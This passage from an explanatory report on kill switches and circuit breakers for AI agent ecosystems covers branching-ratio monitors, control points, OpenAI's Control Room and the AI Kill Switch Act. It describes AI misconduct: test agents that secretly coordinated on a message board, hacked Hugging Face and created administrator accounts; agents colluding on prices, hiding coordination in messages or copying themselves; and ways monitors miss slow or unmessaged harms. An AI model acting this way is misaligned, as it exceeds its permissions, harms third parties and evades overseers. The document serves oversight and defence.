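Eziz therefore calculates the ratio separately at each depth, meaning the number of steps from the original post. A monitor could do the same. If normal work ends within 20 steps, the monitor could track only actions after step 20 and check whether each still sets off about one more. A long workflow would not trip this trigger, but a loop would reach step 20 in 40 seconds if each step took two seconds.

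Records of replies still miss some feedback. An agent may read thirty posts and then write a new one, which the records treat as spontaneous. If it acts on several messages at once, the monitor has to choose which one to count as the cause. The figure of 0.65 is therefore probably too low a measure of how much Moltbook's agents influenced each other.

### Estimating the ratio from timing

A monitor without such records has to infer the ratio from when actions happen. The usual tool is the Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of later events. In the simplest version, the rate at time *t* is

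μ + η × (sum over past events of *g*(time since the event))

where *g* describes how the influence fades and its total over all time is 1. Software searches for the values of μ, η and *g* that best explain the observed times.

In 2014, Stephen Hardiman and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud published a simple way to estimate η using only counts of actions. If actions are independent, the variance of the number per period is about equal to its average. Cascades bunch actions together, which makes the variance larger. Over periods long enough to contain whole cascades, the variance divided by the average approaches 1 / (1 − η)², which is 4 at η = 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 400 at 0.95. A monitor can calculate this ratio from its counts and solve for η.

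Ordinary changes in demand can make the shortcut overestimate the branching ratio. Suppose agents never react to each other, but people start an average of 100 actions a minute during half of the day and 300 during the other half. The overall average is 200. The variance is 10,200, of which 10,000 comes from the switch between quiet and busy periods and 200 from chance. Dividing the variance by the average gives 51, which the shortcut converts into a branching ratio of 0.86, although the true ratio is 0.

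Estimates also become less reliable as the ratio approaches 1, when accuracy matters most for a breaker. At η = 0.95 and 2,000 actions a minute, an hourly average typically differs from the true rate by about 115 actions a minute. For the same number of independent actions, the typical error would be about 6 actions a minute.

Nagaraj and Lee left η = 0.95 out of the accuracy figures for their simulations because the estimated rate varied too much. They say the table of branching ratios is the hardest part of their model to estimate from real data, and that it is harder still near 1, where even simulated quantities are difficult to estimate. All the parameter values in their paper are illustrative.

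### The dispute over the ratio in markets

Researchers have tried to measure the branching ratio in the E-mini futures market, but they disagree about whether the market is close to the limit, even though its data are excellent.

In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette fitted a Hawkes process to changes in the E-mini price and found that the share of changes triggered by earlier ones rose from about 30 percent in 1998 to more than 70 percent from 2007 onwards. That would be consistent with automated trading having made the market more reactive.

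In a 2013 paper, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud studied the same contract and found a ratio of about 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. They argued that the market had always been close to the critical point, and that faster trading had only shortened the time over which reactions happened.

Much of the gap comes from how long each model assumes an event's influence lasts. Filimonov and Sornette used a model in which the influence fades quickly, and they fitted it to short stretches of trading. Hardiman and his co-authors let the influence fade slowly, over as much as several days. Their model therefore counts a price change that follows another by three hours partly as a reaction, whereas Filimonov and Sornette's treats it as spontaneous.

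Filimonov and Sornette answered that a ratio near 1 can be an artefact. They generated independent events whose rate sometimes changed, fitted a long-memory model to them and got a ratio of about 1 when the true value was 0. The example above, with its quiet and busy halves of the day, is a simpler case of the same effect. Filimonov and Sornette also blamed the exchange's time stamps, which become unreliable when the exchange groups messages together.

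Neither method is obviously right for a breaker. A breaker set to trip at 0.9 in 2010 would have tripped on unusual days under the short-memory method and every day under the long-memory one. A designer can probably do better by sticking to one method and looking for sudden changes in its results, since a constant bias matters less in a comparison. But a bias that appears only when demand shifts would still cause false alarms.

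AI agents may be easier to study than traders in this respect. An exchange's records don't include the reason for each order, but AI agents can label every action with the identifier of the message they are answering, if their developers agree. Estimating the ratio would then take much less guesswork.

### What happened to an early-warning measure

A second dispute concerns VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), which David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed as a live measure of how one-sided trading is. When trading is one-sided, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell risk ending up with what everyone else is selling, and they may leave the market to avoid it.

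To compute VPIN, an analyst divides trading into batches of equal volume, such as a fiftieth of an average day's volume, and estimates how much of each batch came from eager buyers and eager sellers. If eager buyers account for 700 contracts in a batch of 1,000 and eager sellers for 300, the imbalance is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over about the latest 50 batches. Easley and his co-authors reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the 2010 flash crash.

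Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before. They also found that it predicted volatility poorly, and that most of its predictive power came from a mechanical link with the amount of trading. Easley and his co-authors published a rejoinder defending the measure.

The weak point was how VPIN split volume between buyers and sellers. Easley and his co-authors estimated the split from how the price moved during each short interval, rather than classifying each trade. If the price rose sharply, the formula treated most of the volume as buying. A volatile market therefore produced a high VPIN almost automatically, and because volatility tends to persist, VPIN appeared to forecast it. Andersen and Bondarenko later used nearly exact data on who initiated each trade, and the corrected measure moved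 in the opposite direction to the original.

A designer of agent triggers could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a monitor uses a language model to label each agent's action as cooperative or hostile, and the model mislabels more cooperative actions as hostile when traffic is heavy. The share of actions labeled hostile would rise with traffic, and it might seem to predict overloads that the traffic count already predicted. Designers can guard against this by comparing any elaborate measure with a plain count on the same past incidents, at the same rate of false alarms. If the elaborate measure doesn't warn earlier or more reliably, the count is better because people can understand and check it.

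One-sidedness is still a sensible thing to measure. When agents buy the same part or send the same instruction to the same service, we can find the share acting alike by counting them, without estimating their motives.

### A shared cause can look like feedback

If thousands of agents act within a few seconds, they may be reacting to each other or to the same outside event. Nagaraj and Lee explain that total activity looks much the same in three situations. Agents may share a hidden influence, such as a faulty update to the model they all run on. One agent's action may directly trigger another's, or each agent may adjust its behaviour to what the average agent is doing. They argue that even with more data of the same kind, we can't tell these situations apart without strong assumptions.

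They recommend varying which agents can contact each other. An operator could delay messages between a random tenth of the agent pairs by a few seconds. If activity among those pairs is delayed by the same amount, the messages are causing it. If it is not delayed, the agents are responding to something else. The test causes little disruption on an ordinary day, and it gives the operator a measured ratio to compare with the one estimated from timing.

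A shared cause can do great damage without any feedback between agents. In Wang and Saxena's trading simulation, hundreds of agents sold because they had read the same fake headline. A branching ratio based on agents' messages to each other would have been close to 0 for that first wave of sales, since no agent had prompted another, but traffic or transaction velocity would have jumped. This is a good reason to measure both the amount of activity and the feedback in it.

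### Harms that change no rate

Some harms develop without an unusual amount of activity. Economists have shown in experiments that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by observing how the others respond. Tomašev and colleagues cite this work and warn that AI agents could coordinate on harmful strategies in the same way.

Suppose ten selling agents each sell 1,000 items a day at $10 and, over three months, all raise their prices to $12. If sales fall to 950 items each, the number of transactions drops by 5 percent and their total value rises by 14 percent. Both changes are far too gradual to set off a trigger that compares each minute with the previous month. Customers pay $19,000 a day more than the same items would have cost at the old price. A ratio calculated from message records is 0 because the agents have not sent one another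 any messages.

Finding collusion requires comparing prices with costs over months, or looking for clusters of supposedly independent agents whose prices move together. Prices can also move together harmlessly, when a shared cost rises. Even when collusion is correctly detected, a circuit breaker wouldn't fix it, because the agents would probably resume the same pricing after a pause. An investigator would have to change the agents' instructions or replace the agents.

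*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists other failures that could build up quietly. Agents might hide coordination inside ordinary-looking messages, their communication might gradually become impossible for people to follow, or they might copy themselves. Unlike the first two, copying changes a rate, which a host can measure with a branching ratio that counts each new agent as an action. If the average agent creates more than one lasting copy of itself, the population can grow without limit.

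At the other extreme, an agent can complete a single irreversible act before any measured rate changes. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't reduce the risk from acts that no reviewer could stop in time. Preventing such acts requires removing the agent's ability to perform them or exposing fewer agents to whatever might prompt them.

For each harm, the table lists the signal most likely to reveal it and a check that could distinguish it from a harmless event.

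| Harm | Signal that should move | Harmless event that looks similar | Check that helps tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or automatic replies overload a shared service | Agent traffic rises | A ticket sale or newly active agents | Number of active senders |
| Agents overspend or empty accounts | Transaction velocity rises | Holiday shopping or an operator's own campaign | Whether money leaves the group |
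| Agents set each other off in a growing cascade | Branching ratio nears or passes 1 | A long workflow with a fixed end | Ratio beyond the normal number of steps |
| Many agents make the same mistake at once | Traffic or velocity rises, branching ratio may not | Many people responding to real news | Share of agents acting alike, and whether they share a model |
| Agents wait for each other and stop working | Agent traffic falls | A quiet night or a planned shutdown | Number of unfinished tasks |
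| One group takes over a shared resource | That group's share rises suddenly | A popular service gaining customers | Whether other agents can still get what they need |
| Agents copy themselves | New agents per existing agent rises | A company expanding its service | Whether a person approved the new agents |
| Selling agents keep prices high | No rate changes noticeably | A rise in everyone's costs | Prices compared with costs over months |
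| One agent destroys important data | None in time | Routine deletion of old files | Approval before the action |

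## Finding who can see the signal and who can stop the agents

A trigger is useless unless someone can see the signal and someone can act on it. For US stocks, securities rules provide for both. The processor receives every exchange's quotes and trades, and when the listing exchange declares a pause, every other venue is legally required to pause too. Shares trade only on exchanges and through brokers registered with regulators, so there is a complete list of the places that must stop. The arrangement is weaker in its links to other markets, such as the conference call between the stock exchanges and CME.

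AI agents have nothing comparable yet. Their activity passes through control points, such as model providers, gateways and payment networks, where someone can slow or stop it. But each operator sees only part of what the agents do.

### What each operator can see and stop

An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and controls which actions the agent can take. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools, so someone has to cut off either the model or the tools.

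Suppose one of the purchasing agents from the earlier example orders 500 parts. Its harness runs on a machine rented from a cloud host and sends the text of the task to a model provider, which returns the next step. The harness looks up the supplier's stock through a tool protocol, a shared format for connecting agents to other software. It may also negotiate with the supplier's agent through an agent-to-agent protocol. Its requests leave the company through a gateway, a server that inspects passing traffic, and may go through another gateway in front of the supplier's website. A payment network moves the money, and if the supplier sells through a marketplace, the marketplace records the order.

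| Control point | What the operator sees | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text of requests and replies, by customer account | Any further output from its models | Agents on other models, and programs that its agents have already started |
| Cloud host | Computing use, network connections and the account holder, but usually not encrypted content | The machine, its network access or its login credentials | Agents on other clouds or private machines |
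| Tool and agent-to-agent protocols | Nothing centrally, since a protocol is only a format and each end keeps its own records | Either end can refuse a call | Any exchange that both ends want to continue |
| Company or web gateway | Sender, destination and rate of requests, and sometimes their content | Requests that pass through it | Traffic on other routes, and agents that pass for human visitors |
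| Payment network | Payer, recipient, amount and time | Payments and accounts | Free actions, and payments on other networks |
| Marketplace | Listings, orders and accounts on its own site | Orders and accounts | Deals made elsewhere |

A marketplace would have the best view of the purchasing loop. It could add up every order for the scarce part, whichever models the buyers' agents used, and suspend sales of that part alone. But if the suppliers sold from their own websites, nobody would see the total.

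A model provider sees much more detail, but only for its own customers, which can badly mislead it. Suppose the branching ratio is 0.9 across all the purchasing agents, and one provider runs 40 percent of them. If the reactions are spread evenly, each action the provider sees sets off only 0.36 further actions among its own customers. The provider would conclude that each spontaneous action leads to about 1.6 actions in total, when the true number is 10.

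The provider could correct this without seeing the other 60 percent. If every message carried the identifier of the message that prompted it, the provider would find that nine in ten of its agents' actions were reactions, some of them to agents it doesn't run. For this measure, a shared labelling format could do much of what the processor does for stocks. It wouldn't help with totals, because someone would still have to add up everyone's figures to know how many parts all the agents ordered.

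### Agents on downloaded models

Some developers publish their models as files for anyone to download. Once someone runs a copy on a private machine, the developer can't see what it does or withdraw it. This matters more as downloadable models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon match its own models' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses.

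The other control points still apply to these agents. A large population needs many machines, which most people would have to rent, so a cloud host could stop the agents by closing the account. But the host would first have to know that the customer was running agents, and a machine running a language model for agents may look much like one running it for a customer-service chatbot. A cloud host can't stop agents on private hardware. To affect anyone else, though, those agents still have to deal with websites, payment networks and marketplaces, whose operators can refuse them without knowing which model they use.

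### What OpenAI and Hugging Face saw in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident is a good test of the map because OpenAI held several of the control points. It provided the models, ran the machines and operated the internal server that the agents used as a message board.

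*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

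OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from that investigation and from OpenAI's own accounts, including its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

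| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of a shared internal server at OpenAI |
| 8 | An agent posts the first message on the main message board |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12–13 | Many of the agents' runs end, and traffic on the board falls |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
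| 20 | OpenAI links them to Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 21 | OpenAI makes the link public |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all jobs using the family of models mainly responsible |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version that it had missed |

The agents went from a first message to a joint attack on Hugging Face in less than three days. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after that message, almost a week after the attack ended.

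A trigger based on total traffic might not have helped, because 70,000 messages and files over five days is only about ten a minute, which is very little for tens of thousands of agents. But these agents were supposed to have no contact at all, so the right baseline was zero. Against that baseline, fifty agents writing to each other was already extreme, but to notice it, someone would have had to recognise the entries on the server as messages.

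One OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know the board existed or what it meant. So even within one company, one group could see the signal and a different group could act on it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies' teams connected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When the companies compared their findings three days later, OpenAI had found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its records. A shared channel for reporting unusual agent activity might have brought this evidence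 together sooner, though OpenAI's part only came to light on 19 July.

A trigger can also stop too many agents. One that halted all AI agents on 11 July would have halted those defending Hugging Face.

Shutting the models down took much longer than blocking the evaluation. OpenAI blocked the evaluation within about a day of the alert, but did not report that the whole model family was shut down until 23 July, and it found the last version six days later. The missed version had little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. To stop a model quickly, an operator needs a current list of everywhere it is running.

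### Counting agents that choose their own names

A price band works without anyone knowing who is trading, but many measures of agent activity depend on knowing which agent did what. The July messages show how hard that can be. The agents picked their own names, and after one called itself PHASEONE10841, a later one used PHASEONE with a different ending. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent. OpenAI treated the rest of the second agent's name as confidential, so the published report leaves it out. If companies guard details like that during a friendly investigation, they may be slow to share live data with competitors.

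The investigators had time and access to more than a thousand full transcripts, but they still had to reconstruct message times, and they warn that their data miss a small part of the agents' communication. A live monitor would have to count faster and with less information.

The count of active senders can vary enormously with how a system assigns identities. In July, 1,200 agents sent an average of about 58 messages and files each. A monitor would have counted one very busy user if they had all shared a login, or about 70,000 users if each message had come from a new account, which might look like a surge of new users. Counting active senders, the suggested way to tell an overload from a crowd, works only if agents can't create identities freely.

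Security specialists therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular, who wants that identity to be separate from the person who launched the agent, with permissions that cover only its task. When an agent uses an employee's login, its records look like the employee's own work. Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert suggests that firms list their agents, divide them into small groups and use their cloud platform's existing controls to limit or revoke each one's access.

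This works for agents that a company runs itself. On the open web, nobody can make every agent register. A gateway could instead give each identified agent its own limit, say 100 requests a minute, and make all unidentified traffic share a limit of 10,000. An operator would then gain nothing by creating a thousand new accounts unless it could get them identified. The drawback is that people who browse anonymously would compete with unidentified agents for the same 10,000 requests.

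It also helps a monitor to know who is responsible for an agent and which model it runs on. If a thousand agents suddenly act alike, a shared model is one of the first explanations to check. Counting owners instead of agents can make a measure harder to inflate, just as counting the recipients of x402 payments removed most of the duplicate listings.

### A switch inside one company

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works.

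1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves agents, OpenAI must already have approved a safety case for it, which is a documented argument that the work is safe.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
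4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends the identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engine then refuses all further requests from it.

The 35-second delay comes from caching. The engines handle so many requests that they rely on recently stored permissions, so a job may keep running briefly on a permission that Control Room has just withdrawn. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

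OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code varies between teams and changes often, whereas all jobs reach the models through a few similar paths. An agent that takes over its own harness still can't produce output unless the engine allows it. Control Room also issues the identifiers, so agents can't choose their own names as they did on the message board.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject every request. At launch this applied only to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the rest were to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Rejecting everything is a reasonable default for research, where the harm is lost time. It would be riskier for a model that hospitals or power companies were using, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to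 customers.

Control Room solves only the last step of the July problem. The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to stop a job, and in July that decision came 11 days after the first message. OpenAI has also strengthened its monitoring with systems that read the reasoning models write out before they act and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it watches. Detecting the signal is therefore much slower than acting on it, and probably takes more computing.

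CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a terminated job's ordinary code may keep running without the model. Agents can also create things that cutting off the models would not remove, such as the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff had to remove in the first hours of 20 July. According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms.

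Control Room can stop many jobs at once, but to work as an ecosystem-level trigger it needs something else to identify which jobs belong together. The agents on the July board came from several batches that OpenAI launched on different days, so a trigger would have needed to find the job identifier of every agent writing to the board.

### Switches at a company's gateway

Most companies use other firms' models, so they can't install a check in the engine, but they can put one at the gateway. Sherlock recommends sending agents' tool calls through a gateway server and watching for spikes in calls, unusually large downloads or repeated attempts to do things the agent isn't permitted to do. If the gateway holds the credentials for the tools, it can also cut off one agent or all of them by refusing to use those credentials for them.

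He also suggests credentials that expire. If every agent's access lasts 15 minutes and the gateway renews it automatically, an operator can stop all the agents by turning off renewal. The last of them loses access within 15 minutes, even if nobody has a complete list of them. That is slower than 35 seconds, but it would have cut off a forgotten version like the one OpenAI found on 29 July. It doesn't help if agents have obtained other credentials, as the July agents did.

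The hardware maker Nvidia also launched Sentry on 28 September 2026. IT Brew describes it as a way to monitor and quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries.

It is still unsettled who should have the authority to stop an agent. When an agent is part of a business program, both the vendor that sells the program and the customer's technology chief may be able to stop it, and IT Brew asks which of them should decide. Stock markets avoided this problem by naming one listing exchange for each stock. A contract could do the same for agents by stating in advance who may stop them and what reading of the signal would justify it.

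### Government orders and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

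Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order on the company's own systems, and that officials could check afterwards through audits and inspections. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so a company might first have to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

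The market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when the index falls to a set level, and no official has to judge what caused the fall. But under the bill, the secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Many of the qualifying events involve misconduct by one system, such as sabotaging an order to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors, whereas in the purchasing loop every agent follows its instructions. The bill also covers unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. That might include a loop, but only after the damage had occurred.

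The bill's coverage has gaps too. It would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only if the company runs the system, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. It would seem to exclude developers that only publish their models for download, and most people who run a copy. It's unclear whether the bill would have covered the research model that led the July attack, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

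Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first objection is strong for anything as fast as the July agents, because a secretary who has to consult two other officials can't act within minutes. The requirement to build the controls could still be useful, because companies could connect them to their own automatic triggers.

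A Senate bill announced in September 2026 also proposes an "emergency button" for AI systems. Both bills were still proposals when IT Brew reported on them that autumn.

### Is it like shutting down the internet?

Jason Rebholz, chief executive of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is nearly impossible today, and compared it to asking, "Can we shut down the internet globally?" He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out of their systems. This advice suits his company, which sells tools for monitoring agents, but what happened in July supports it, because Hugging Face protected its systems without any power over OpenAI's models.

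The market-wide halt covers only US trading, so people can still sell the same companies' shares in Frankfurt. Market regulators never attempted a universal switch. A trigger for agents could likewise cover only the operators that have agreed to obey it or are legally required to. The question is how many agents it would have to reach to be effective.

For a cascade, the answer can be well short of all of them. Suppose each action sets off η further actions, spread evenly across all agents, and a trigger stops a share *s* of the agents. Each remaining action now sets off only (1 − *s*) × η actions by agents that are still running. The cascade dies out if that number is below 1, which means

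*s* > 1 − 1 / η

Stopping 17 percent of the agents is enough to end a cascade at η = 1.2, but it takes half of them at η = 2 and 80 percent at η = 5. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the share of a population that must be immune to stop an outbreak. If two or three large model providers ran most of the agents in a loop, they could end a mild cascade on their own, even with every downloaded model still running.

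The calculation fails if the agents outside the trigger react mainly to each other, because stopping the rest would barely affect them. It also fails if buyers respond to the stop by switching to agents that the trigger can't reach. It doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, where a few remaining agents may be enough to complete it. None of these problems arises inside one company's platform, where the operator can stop every agent, unless the agents get out of the platform.

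### A breaker with no operator

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services that run as programs on blockchains. A decentralised exchange swaps tokens automatically, with no staff who could halt it, and its creators usually make the program impossible to change. In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, Vander Vos argues that nobody can impose a market-wide halt in DeFi because nobody controls all the places where tokens trade. Vander Vos, who works at Circle, the issuer of the dollar stablecoin USDC, proposes putting the circuit breaker inside the token.

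The token's program stores a time and blocks all transfers until that time has passed. When the breaker trips, the program sets the time five minutes ahead, which stops transfers by any exchange or person until then. This doesn't require trading venues to cooperate, whereas LULD needs every venue to block forbidden trades.

Vander Vos compares three ways to trip the circuit breaker. The token can check the market price before every transfer, which misses nothing but makes each transfer slower and more expensive. An outside service can watch the market and call the token when the price moves too far. That is cheaper, but someone could attack or manipulate the service. Or the token can check the price at intervals, but an attacker might use the gaps between checks.

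The first method is easy to get wrong on Ethereum, where a transaction that ends in an error undoes every change it has made. If the transfer that trips the breaker ends in an error, it also erases the new pause time, and the token stays open to the next transfer. So the program has to block the triggering transfer without raising an error.

Many tokens exist on several blockchains. Vander Vos would have the first blockchain whose breaker trips send a halt message to the others, though people could still trade on those until the message arrives. Each token's holders would vote on the trip level and pay for the monitoring.

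Such a breaker could reach the AI agents that are hardest to find. Agents that pay through x402 use stablecoins, so pausing the token would stop their payments regardless of which model or machine they ran on or how many addresses they had created. A price trigger would miss a payment cascade, because a stablecoin's price should stay at one dollar. But the design allows any trigger that the program can check, such as the number of transfers in the last minute.

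The pause would also freeze the money of everyone else who holds the token. Agents could switch to another stablecoin, and people could keep trading claims on the paused token, such as shares in a pool that holds it. If a token is already in use and its program can't be changed, its issuer has to launch a new version with a breaker and persuade holders to move, while the old version still works without one.

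## Setting the trip level within the time available

If the trip level is too low, the trigger stops agents that are doing nothing wrong. If it is too high, the stop comes after the damage. The room between the two depends on the escape time, which is the time from the start of a harmful process until it passes the level that the trigger should prevent. In the fourth chapter of their paper on agents and financial stability, Nagaraj and Lee derive a condition for a trigger to work:

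expected detection delay + reaction time < escape time

Detection delay is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm, and reaction time is the time from the alarm until the agents have stopped. In OpenAI's July incident, the attack on Hugging Face began within three days of the agents' first message, but the alert came 11 days after that message, so even an instant stop could not have kept the attack from starting.

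A designer can set a trip level in five steps.

1. Choose a baseline, the level of activity that counts as normal.
2. Estimate how far normal activity strays from the baseline.
3. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and set the trip level to match.
4. Calculate how long the trigger would take to detect a real problem.
5. Add the reaction time and compare the total with the escape time. If the total is too long, go back and change something.

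Writing these choices down lets other people check them. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has drafted rules with principles for how trading venues calibrate their circuit breakers, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

### Choosing a baseline

Agent traffic is growing too fast for a fixed baseline, so the baseline has to move. But a moving baseline also rises when traffic grows slowly, so the trigger can miss that growth. Suppose a monitor compares each day's messages with the average of the previous seven days and trips at twice that average. If traffic rises by 10 percent every day, each day's count is about 1.44 times the average. The trigger never trips, although traffic after a month is about 17 times its starting level. Traffic would have to grow faster than about 21 percent a day to trip it. The LULD price bands miss slow falls in the same way.

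A second trigger with an older baseline would catch most slow rises. If it tripped at three times the traffic of 30 days earlier, it would catch the 10 percent rise in under two weeks. The eightyfold annual growth that HUMAN Security measured wouldn't trip it, because traffic growing at that rate rises to about 1.4 times its starting level in a month. A very slow rise could still get past both triggers, so the designer also needs a fixed ceiling, such as the most messages a shared service can handle. Only people should be able to raise that ceiling.

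Past incidents can also distort a baseline. Suppose the counts for the same minute on the last four Mondays were 39,000, 40,000, 41,000 and 400,000, the last during a runaway loop. Their average is 130,000, so a trigger set at three times the average would not trip below 390,000. The median is 40,500, which gives a more sensible trip level of 121,500.

Comparing each minute's activity with the same minute in earlier weeks accounts for daily and weekly peaks but not for holiday shopping or the end of the tax year. Last year's figures would help, but many agent systems are too new to have them. An operator can enter known events in advance and raise the baseline for those hours. This reduces false alarms, but a real problem during those hours must then grow larger before it trips the breaker, which leaves less time to stop it.

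The designer also has to decide whether old events should count for less as time passes or as new actions occur. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a running score of a coding agent's problems and halves it every 150 seconds. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs, changing only the time between actions. With gaps of one second or less, every run set off the alarm, which then stayed on until the run ended. With 60-second gaps, only one did.

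A simpler monitor that Modgil built shows why. Each error adds 0.15 to a score that fades over time and can't go above 1, and the alarm sounds at 0.7. Suppose an agent makes an error on every fourth action. If it acts every 1.5 seconds, it makes an error every 6 seconds, so the score hardly fades between errors and climbs to 1. If it acts once a minute, the score loses about two-thirds of its value between errors and never rises much above 0.22.

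Modgil measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, which would keep the alarm on, but in only five runs of a small model. In a correction, Modgil reports that a production system with larger models acted more slowly, and that the score never reached its maximum during the system's shorter sessions.

A monitor that discounted past activity with each action instead of each second gave the same results at every pace. But it would miss agents that only sped up, which a traffic trigger is meant to catch. A sensible approach is to track the failure rate by action count and the volume of actions by clock time, because overload depends on how many actions a service receives in a given period.

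A baseline from one system may not suit another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that its monitors had to be recalibrated for every deployment. The monitors learned only from healthy runs, which is encouraging for ecosystem-level triggers because few operators have records of many agents failing together.

### Normal variation and false alarms

Suppose agents send an average of 400 messages a minute. If the messages are independent, the count typically varies by about 20 either way, the square root of 400. If the counts follow a bell curve, one normal minute in 10,000 has more than about 474 messages.

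If the agents react to each other, the count varies more. At a branching ratio of 0.9, its standard deviation can reach 200, which raises the level exceeded in one normal minute in 10,000 to about 1,144. A designer who assumed independence and kept the trigger at 474 would stop the agents in more than a third of normal minutes.

Real traffic probably has more extreme minutes than a bell curve predicts, so past records are a safer guide than the curve. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets its monitor's threshold using only data in which nothing changed. It tests a range of thresholds and takes the most sensitive one that keeps false alarms within the target.

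The target depends on how often the monitor checks. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. In an invented example, if each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the trigger trips by mistake about 53 times a year, or about once a week. At 1 in a million, it trips by mistake about once in two years.

If a real emergency happens once a year, only one trip in 54 is real at the looser setting, and staff will probably learn to switch the agents back on without investigating. At the stricter setting, about two trips in three are real, but the setting is much harder to verify. An operator would need about two years of records to expect even one false trip, and agent traffic is unlikely to stay comparable for that long, so the designer has to extrapolate from less extreme minutes.

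Monitoring more things produces more false alarms. If an operator watches 1,000 services, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per minute, one of them trips by mistake about every ten minutes. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the same problem in monitors that check each token (a word or piece of a word) of a language model's output for invented facts. A typical output there has about 120 tokens, so keeping false alarms to 1 percent of outputs requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 per token.

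A monitor that checks repeatedly can raise so many false alarms that it becomes useless, unless its trip level accounts for the repetition. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of detecting changes in systems that use one AI model to grade another. In streams where nothing had changed, a common rolling-window test raised false alarms in 75 percent of those from one dataset and 67 percent of those from another. A method designed for continuous checking raised false alarms in 3 percent.

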